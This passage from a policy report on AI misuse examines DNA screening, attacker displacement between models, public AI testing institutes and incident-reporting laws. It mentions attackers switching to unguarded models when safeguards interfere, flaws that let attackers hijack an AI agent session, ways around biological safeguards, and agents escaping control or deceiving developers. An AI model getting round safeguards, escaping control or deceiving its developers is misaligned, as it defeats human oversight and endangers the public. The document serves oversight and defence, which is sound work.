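Influence operators also try to remove more obvious signs of AI. Google investigated a platform that instructed models to add typing errors and local slang to posts. The platform also gave generated images grain and uneven lighting so they would look like smartphone photographs.

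Signed records are probably more useful for showing that something is genuine. If a newspaper signs its photographs, readers can check whether an image bearing its logo came from its cameras. But this only helps if cameras, websites and phones all preserve the record. In their priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name standardisation and adoption as the main barriers to using watermarks and similar tools against child abuse images.

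### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen for biological misuse without access to the AI model. Someone who designs a dangerous protein or virus on a private computer still needs physical genetic material to make it, and many laboratories buy DNA from these companies. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and hold the shipment while a specialist reviews the order.

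AI can make the comparison less reliable. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers used openly available design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. Screening programs failed to recognise many of them. The researchers then worked with the programs' makers on a patch, after which the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

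The work was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many variants would have been harmful. The 97% figure also leaves out variants that the researchers judged less likely to work, and that judgement could be wrong. Still, a 3% miss rate is less alarming for a DNA supplier than for a chatbot, because a chatbot user whose request is refused can rephrase it in seconds, while a customer whose order fails screening has already given the supplier a name, a delivery address and evidence of intent.

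The researchers restricted access to their most sensitive data and told the makers of screening software before publishing. Security researchers report software flaws in a similar way, but here a few screening programs protect many suppliers, so updating them is much easier than persuading every hospital to install a patch.

Screening is less effective if buyers can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but legal obligations are patchy. Under a 2024 American framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for mandatory screening for federally funded institutions and for data sharing between suppliers. At the end of 2025, no American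 law required every supplier to screen every order.

The British government's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act, which would need approval from the European Parliament and member states to become law. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still listed global screening among their priorities in July 2026. Even a universal rule for suppliers would not cover DNA that people make on their own machines, unless the rule also applied to the machines.

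### Disease surveillance

If screening fails, the next sign of an attack may be someone falling ill. Health agencies look for unusual patterns in hospital visits, laboratory results and sewage. They can detect an outbreak without knowing whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, and their methods work whichever AI model an attacker used, if any.

Finding the cause can take far longer. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials detected the outbreak quickly, but it took more than a year to establish that it was deliberate, according to *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination of restaurant salad bars* (Török et al., 1997). If AI might have been involved, investigators would also have to establish whether the attacker consulted a chatbot. Patients'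 blood tests can't show this, so investigators would need the attacker's computer or a confession.

Detecting an infectious disease outbreak early helps even if no one identifies who caused it. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and the total doubles every four days. If it is detected on day 28, there are already 12,800 infections. If better surveillance detects it on day 16, there are only 1,600, so health officials have an eighth as many people to find and treat.

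### Why biology has a better checkpoint

A DNA order comes before the harm, passes through a fairly small number of companies, and contains information about what the buyer wants to make. Few records have all three advantages. A hacker doesn't need a delivery, only code, network connections and stolen passwords, which can be copied or replaced within minutes. Attackers may go through companies that rent out servers, but the rental records don't show what the servers are for.

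Influence campaigns are somewhere in between. They need accounts that look real, and social media companies control registration. Google found a contractor building a platform to run more than 100,000 accounts through virtual phones in the cloud. Each new account would spend an "aging" period on ordinary browsing before it posted any propaganda. A social media company could look for thousands of accounts created on similar virtual devices, whatever model wrote the posts. But it would learn what the accounts were for only once they began to post, and honest people also open accounts and scroll for weeks without writing anything.

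Biology has this advantage partly because, with current technology, laboratories don't commonly make their own DNA. If they did, there would be fewer orders to inspect, and screening would have to move to DNA synthesis machines or their chemical supplies.

### Whether monitoring drives attackers away

One argument against strict monitoring is that attackers can switch to other models, and there is direct evidence that some do. In the ten databases Check Point examined, safeguards visibly interfered only with an operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models. An FBI alert found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated among ARTEX attackers, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

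The FBI attributed this to the models' capability and low price as well as their lack of visible guardrails, so capability and price alone might have attracted many attackers. Some attackers also use monitored and unmonitored models together, as exploit_agent did. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* describes another case, in which one operator had connected more than ten models to hacking tools, so a ban by one provider would hardly have interrupted the operation.

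Whether displacement makes things worse depends on how many attackers leave and how good the substitute is. Suppose 100 attackers use a hosted model, and each has a 10% chance of success unless the provider stops them. Lax monitoring stops 20 of them, so an average of 8 attacks succeed. Strict monitoring stops half of the attackers who stay and none who leave.

| Attackers who leave | Successes if the substitute is as good | Successes if the substitute gives a 7% chance |
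|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 |

Strict monitoring backfires if more than 60 of the 100 leave for an equally good substitute, but it helps even if all of them leave for the weaker one. The objection therefore gets stronger as open-weight models catch up, and it is weakest for the newest capabilities, which have no open equivalent yet.

The calculation leaves out the intelligence investigators lose when an attacker leaves. That loss is a good reason to delay some bans, but not enough reason to answer dangerous requests just to keep watching attackers, especially in biology, where one good answer could matter more than months of intelligence.

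Displaced attackers may be detectable elsewhere because they need computing power, and Amazon's decoys caught agents trying to steal it. Use can also go unmonitored only because a provider chooses not to monitor it. DeepSeek offers a hosted service as well as open weights, and it could screen its hosted customers just as American companies screen theirs.

### Whether detection comes too late

Even when an attack is detected immediately, there may not be time to respond. In August 2026, an attacker probably helped by AI took over 440 servers running PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l'IA trouver et exploiter* reports that the attacker gained control of the whole network at twelve victims, in one case within five minutes. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, says an alert can arrive in seconds, while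 deciding to shut down an important system takes an hour.

Companies can make some of those decisions in advance. Suppose software automatically disconnects any laptop that shows suspicious activity, and raises 20 false alarms a month that each take half an hour to clear. The company loses ten hours of work a month, which is a small loss for the protection it gets. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records 20 times a month would be dangerous, so for those systems it makes more sense to follow Roth's main advice and remove every connection and feature that people don't need. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, argues in the Hindustan Times that defenders will have to use AI agents themselves. He may well be right about the speed required, though Google sells security products.

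Detecting an attack after it has harmed one victim can still help protect others. The PaperCut attacker hit organisations in 48 countries in a campaign that began four days after the flaws became public. A quick warning from the first victim could have helped the other 439 disconnect their servers in time. Detection can help in the same way with an infectious disease, since most of the harm comes after the first cases.

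The objection is much stronger for a single attack that does all its damage at once, such as releasing a poison in a crowded building. Detection afterwards can help doctors choose a treatment and police find the culprit, and the prospect of getting caught may deter some people. But it can't undo the deaths or deter somebody who expects to die. For such an attack, the useful signals appear during preparation, when a supplier can still refuse to ship an order.

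## Building public bodies to measure and monitor

DNA suppliers see orders, cloud companies see bills and model providers see conversations, but nobody is required to combine this information. Governments are better placed than any company to do so, and they can also test models on behalf of people who have no dealings with a developer. Britain, the United States and the European Union have all set up bodies for some of this work since 2023. These bodies differ most in whether they can require access to a model and in what happens when they find a problem.

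### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments track AI as routinely as they track inflation or road traffic. The first public body for this purpose was created two years later. Officials at the time of the proposal mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about some question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. For example, a measurement might establish that an AI system can attack other software by itself. Monitoring could reveal that offensive uses were developing much faster than defensive ones, and the government could then put more money into defence.

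Whittlestone and Clark used face recognition as their precedent. In 2018, a research project called Gender Shades found that systems from five companies worked better for some genders and skin colours than for others. A year later, NIST tested more than a hundred systems and published the disparities it found. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products.

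Whittlestone and Clark wanted civil servants to set the objectives and keep the core data and tools, while universities and companies did some of the technical work. Officials who run tests themselves learn skills that other departments can use, and they can adapt the tests when ministers' questions change. Whittlestone and Clark thought the most likely failure was a measurement body with no connection to the people who make decisions, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a particular official who needed the answer. In the cheapest version of their proposal, a government would give more money to teams that already did similar work.

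They predicted that if governments did nothing, new AI products would surprise officials and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their own interests. The hurried American ban on Mythos in June 2026 fits the first prediction fairly well. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that the ban responded to a vulnerability which Anthropic claimed was common across many openly available models. But the United States already had a testing centre that had run dozens of evaluations, so a lack of measurement can't be the whole explanation. The country also lacked an agreed rule for turning a test result into a decision.

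Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal technology. (Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have had to provide that access.) This limit is reasonable for face recognition, where the product on sale is the one that does the harm. But the customer's version of a language model refuses dangerous requests, and customers get it only on release day, when much of the time for preparing defences has gone. Public testers now ask instead for unreleased models with the safeguards off, and they usually depend on the developer's goodwill to get them.

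### Choices in setting up a public tester

A government can ask developers for access to their models or compel them to give it. Asking is quicker because it needs no new law, and a willing developer may offer help that a law could not easily specify, such as engineers who explain how to get the model to perform at its best. But a developer that is only asked can withhold the model that worries it most. Leicht and Phillips-Robins imagine executives who discover dangerous biological abilities in their next model. If no rule obliges them to tell the government, and the last company to report a danger had its product banned, they might well keep quiet. A crackdown therefore makes voluntary access less useful the next time. Compulsion treats competitors alike, but a reluctant company can provide only the minimum, and officials have to know what to ask for.

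The tester can be a civilian body or part of the security services. Security agencies know a lot about attackers and can use classified intelligence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that these agencies are biased towards secrecy and central control, struggle to adapt to technology that companies develop, and have limited experience of domestic regulation. If an intelligence agency decided in secret that nobody should publish a particular open-weight model, the developer would have few ways to challenge the evidence. A civilian body can instead bring in expertise from other parts of government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes a taskforce called TRAINS, through which specialists from across the US government take part in CAISI's evaluations and comment on them. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments.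 This arrangement seems sensible, provided the civilian body remains in charge.

Testing before release gives defenders a head start, but the result applies only to the version tested. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, a later checkpoint finished a simulated attack that the first had failed to finish, which shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Developers may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a review that starts shortly before release will miss any danger from that use. Ideally, a public tester should test a model when the developer starts using it internally, again before release, and again after major updates. For open-weight models, the test before release matters most because nobody can recall the weights, and testers have to assume that users will remove the safeguards.

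Governments also have to decide how much to publish about their tests, and they have a good reason to keep the questions secret. In October 2026, CAISI and the company Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models generally got about half of them right, and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A Scale executive explained that models learn the content of widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions they have never seen. A government can keep its questions secret and still publish the scores, as Scale did.

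The White House has disclosed much less. On 3 August 2026, it said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework covers their hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics, or when companies would start to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Disclosing the detailed tasks might help attackers, but it is hard to see how disclosing the start date would. Outsiders need the metrics to judge whether passing means anything.

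### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The three best-known public bodies have made different choices.

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Research organisation in the science ministry | Centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Part of the European Commission |
| Main job | Test models, research safeguards, advise ministers | Test models, develop standards, act as industry's contact point | Enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
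| Annual money | About $80 million | $10 million | From the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with recent departures | More than 125, many of whom don't test models |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand if necessary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

CAISI is small, but by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. That month, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their 2024 agreements, bringing the total to five developers. The agreements cover testing before and after release, but they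 are voluntary, and a developer that declined to sign would break no rule.

AISI's access is voluntary too, but it has about eight times the money and has published far more about its methods. Its closeness to the developers is an advantage, but could be hard to keep if AISI became a regulator, because a company may hesitate to show an unfinished model to people who could later fine it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

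Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, require access to the model through an API or to its source code, and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets the legal threshold for the most capable models, which the AI Act presumes is met at 10^25 training operations. However, the Act does not require approval before release, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

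These powers are too new to judge by results, and they will be of little use if the Office can't tell a good test from a poor one. In 2025, it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help measuring risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Whittlestone and Clark would approve of contractors as long as officials chose what to measure and could understand the results.

The institutes' clearest results so far have been changes to safeguards rather than stopped releases. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a working day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around its biological safeguards, some of which led to repairs.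 Both institutes made products safer, but OpenAI decided what to repair and what to tell the public. The White House ordered the one dramatic intervention, the June 2026 ban, which neither institute had the power to order.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

CAISI's position worsened as demand for its work grew. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November Associated Press investigation carried by La Nación, describes more serious problems. The centre had no permanent director. One had lasted a few days in April and his successor resigned after a few months, leaving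 the head of NIST to do both jobs. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since a body close to the president may have more say over decisions but less freedom to publish unwelcome results. The informality is itself a problem because outsiders cannot see who asked for what. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal for strengthening the administration's policy, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional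 faith".

Britain moved in the opposite direction. Its October budget gave AISI another £120 million, about twice the institute's annual funding, and set aside £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In September, the government had made AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Such appointments are one way to keep a measurement body from being ignored.

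On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the speed of AI progress. They said that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The letter mainly concerned loss of control rather than misuse, but it is a good example of a public body giving an unwelcome warning that the public could read within two days.

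Burnham also told the committee that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that is true, the country needs to act quickly, but the claim would be much more persuasive if a monitoring body published its definition of "AI-assisted" and counted attacks the same way every month.

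### What developers must report

Incident reports record events that testing can only show to be possible. Until recently, developers decided whether to disclose an incident. Several laws now require them to report incidents to a public body, though they usually do not require public disclosure.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
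| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of similarly large models | Broadly similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
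| US federal practices of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | CAISI and the National Security Agency | None, because reporting is voluntary |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Illinois lawmakers have their own measure, SB 315. A developer with customers in all these places may therefore have to report one incident to several offices, each with its own form and deadline. California's law reduces this burden a little by letting developers follow a federal rule instead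 if the state accepts it as equivalent.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. California's critical safety incidents include death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of a model, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Under California's definitions, Anthropic would probably not have had to report GTG-1002, the espionage group that targeted about thirty organisations. The phishing campaign that Microsoft described would be even less likely to qualify. The EU's threshold is lower, because a single death can count if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly, though the connection could be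 hard to prove.

The federal practices leave out misuse. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital, the attack therefore doesn't count. The practices are useful for preventing another escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, and they sensibly call for reports of near misses, which are more common than disasters and offer some of the same lessons. But a government that relied on them to track malicious use would learn almost nothing about it.

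Most of these deadlines are also too slow to warn other victims. The key thieves Anthropic called GTG-50020 targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. A report filed after 15 days would have reached the state when the attacks were over, and one filed after 72 hours would have left a day to warn others. Mandatory reports are better suited to finding patterns and checking companies' claims. For emergencies, developers still need a direct line to other companies and to a national computer emergency response team.

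California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. A large company may still obey the Californian law to protect its reputation, but only if others can find out when it breaks the law. California therefore also protects employees who report serious dangers. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

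Barnett wants governments to require more than incident reports. His minimum includes mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and hardware stocks, and protection for whistleblowers. Capability reports would help against misuse because they could arrive before anyone was hurt. An incident law would not require a developer to tell the state that its latest model could help novices make a pathogen. But thieves and spies could use capability reports to find the models most worth stealing, so the office that receives them would need far better security than an ordinary regulator.

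### Licensed private auditors

Governments could leave much of the testing to private organisations. In 2025, a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 813, which in its original form would have let the attorney general license such organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary. If a user later caused injury or damage with a certified model, the developer could cite the certificate in its defence. Supporters hoped that the private organisations would attract experts who wouldn't work for a government salary, and could update their standards faster than a legislature.

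Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, sees some appeal in such schemes but doubts that they would replace much regulation. The auditors need licences, access to confidential systems, and the power to demand information and revoke certificates, all of which depend on the state. The companies they assess also pay them. Stout compares them to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms selling mortgage investments and gave high ratings to many investments that failed in 2008.

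Research on pollution in India suggests a partial remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy all three features. Repeating the measurements would be the hardest, because the state would need testers as good as the auditors, and an assessment of a model's biological abilities is much harder to check than a few chimney readings.

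Stout also objects that certifying a whole model deals poorly with misuse, because the danger comes from particular capabilities and who has access to them. He would rather explore checks on customers for the most sensitive functions, clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, and the wide spread of defensive AI. This is fair for hosted models, but checks on customers do nothing once anyone can download the weights. Governments also can't know which capabilities are sensitive until someone measures them.

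AI companies have also begun to promote independent evaluators without any licensing scheme. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role this leaves for government testing. Government testing still has a role partly because a public body can use classified knowledge of real attackers and keep its test questions from the industry. It can also re-check a private auditor's work, which competing auditors have little reason to do.

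### Working with other countries

Most countries will never have a developer of leading models to regulate, and would get little attention if each demanded its own tests. In 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes to share methods. Its members have run several joint exercises. In one in 2025, they tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, and found them somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A single institute would have struggled to find enough specialists to cover all ten languages, and the finding is useful to fraud investigators in countries where few people speak English.

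Institutes can share the work of testing without repeating each other's tests. Suppose one institute has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous ability. If a second, equally good institute uses independent methods, the chance that at least one detects it rises to 91%. If the second runs the same questions with the same token limit, the chance stays close to 70%, and the developer has done twice the work. Institutes should therefore agree on a few common tests, to check that their results are comparable, and then specialise. They could also test at the same time, since four institutes that each need two weeks would delay a release by eight weeks if they took turns.

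At the end of November 2026, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards, and Britain will use its year leading the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His principles include quick reporting of incidents and independent experts who can check that developers are managing risks. The United States may well refuse. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* recalls President Trump's claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

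China is outside the network of institutes, but its researchers take part in other exchanges. Bengio and colleagues drew up the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a list of priorities for safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Contributors included staff from AISI, the EU AI Office, the Korean and Japanese institutes and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents and describes much research on managing risks as an area of mutual interest, at least where it doesn't expose trade secrets. Agreement among scientists makes it easier to write a common definition of an incident, though it doesn't commit their governments to report anything.

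In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents running on Chinese servers attacked an American power company, American officials could ask Beijing whether it had ordered the attack, and China could shut the servers down if it hadn't. The channel would be less useful against state espionage, because the government answering the call might be the one responsible. Even then, if it promptly denied involvement and investigators later disproved the denial, the other side would have reason to trust its next denial less.

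### Dependence, pay and capture

Voluntary access gives a developer subtle influence over the people who test its models. It can deliver a model late, provide fewer tokens, or imply that a harsh report would make the next test harder to arrange. Testers are aware of this even if the developer never threatens them. The problem is more visible in the British biosecurity initiative. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the initiative will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits probably cost the companies far less than their list price, and scientists do need good models to build defences. But the initiative will depend on two companies whose products may be a source of the danger. The government could reduce this dependence by paying for some access itself and making sure the work could continue on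 other models.

Pay also limits independence. CAISI's $10 million would cover 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for computers. At an industry package of $1 million, it could hire only ten. Public bodies can attract some people with the chance to see several companies' unreleased models or influence policy, but many will leave after a few years for the companies they used to test. A waiting period before such moves would protect the institute's reputation but make recruitment harder. Raising pay is a better first step, since the extra cost of 30 good testers is tiny compared with the damage from one badly judged ban or release.

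Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is hard to recognise from outside. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That could mean the company expects a lenient tester, or that it would rather face one competent federal body than a series of improvised bans. Outsiders can check for capture by seeing whether the body ever publishes results that developers dislike. A centre that publishes nothing can't demonstrate its independence this way, even if its staff are honest.

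Secrecy and capture also reinforce each other. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter could overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Some findings need to stay secret, such as the steps of an attack that nobody can yet stop. A government could let the tester withhold those details for a fixed period while announcing which model it had tested, which dangers it had tested for, and whether the developer had fixed the problem. An independent official with security clearance could review anything the tester wanted to keep secret for longer.

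### A minimum design for a mid-sized state

Suppose a country of 20 million people has no leading AI developer and little chance of forcing one to cooperate. It still has banks, hospitals and water companies to protect. Copying AISI would be too expensive, and much of the work would duplicate AISI's. The country should start with what it can do without anyone's permission and borrow most of the rest.

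| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A unit of about 30 technical staff in a civilian agency | Gives ministers people who can run tests and judge claims from companies and allies |
| A test set kept off the internet, including tasks in local languages and on local equipment | Measures dangers that foreign institutes would overlook |
| Routine testing of every major open-weight model | Shows when a dangerous capability has become available to anyone |
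| An incident desk beside the national computer emergency response team | Collects reports of misuse and warns other likely victims within hours |
| A law requiring developers that sell in the country to copy their foreign incident reports to the desk | Obtains information without inventing another form |
| An agreement with a larger institute | Provides results on unreleased models in exchange for tests or language skills |
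| A budget fixed for five years and a director whom ministers can't dismiss without giving reasons to parliament | Protects unwelcome findings |
| A duty to publish, with a limited right to delay | Lets outsiders check the unit's work |

At $200,000 each, the staff would cost $6 million a year. Running the tests would cost much less. Ten attempts at a simulated network, at 100 million tokens each, would use a billion tokens and cost $5,000, assuming a price of $5 per million. Testing 20 open-weight models this way would cost $100,000, and giving each model 20 such tasks would cost $2 million. With offices and security, the total might be about $10 million, the same as CAISI's budget, although CAISI has a far bigger job.

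The unit should not certify models or approve releases. It would rarely see a closed model in time, and a certificate from 30 people could give buyers false confidence. It also does not need to investigate individual users, which is the job of the police and the providers. If the country later wants private auditors, the unit can assign them and repeat a sample of their tests.

The incident desk should use a broader definition of an incident than California's. It could ask for reports of any case in which AI materially helped an attack on an essential service or a fraud that reached more than a set number of people. The first report might be a phone call saying what happened, who else could be at risk, and what they should do now. The details could follow within two weeks. To encourage honest reports, the law could bar regulators from fining a company based on what it said in that call, while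 still allowing them to punish a company that failed to report.

Finally, each regular test needs a named recipient for its results and an agreed response. For instance, if an open-weight model gets into the simulated control network of a water company, the unit would tell the water regulator the same day, and the regulator would give companies 30 days to disconnect any pumps that staff can operate over the internet. Officials should agree on this response before any model passes the test, and rehearse it once a year to find problems, such as an out-of-date emergency number for the regulator, before a real incident.
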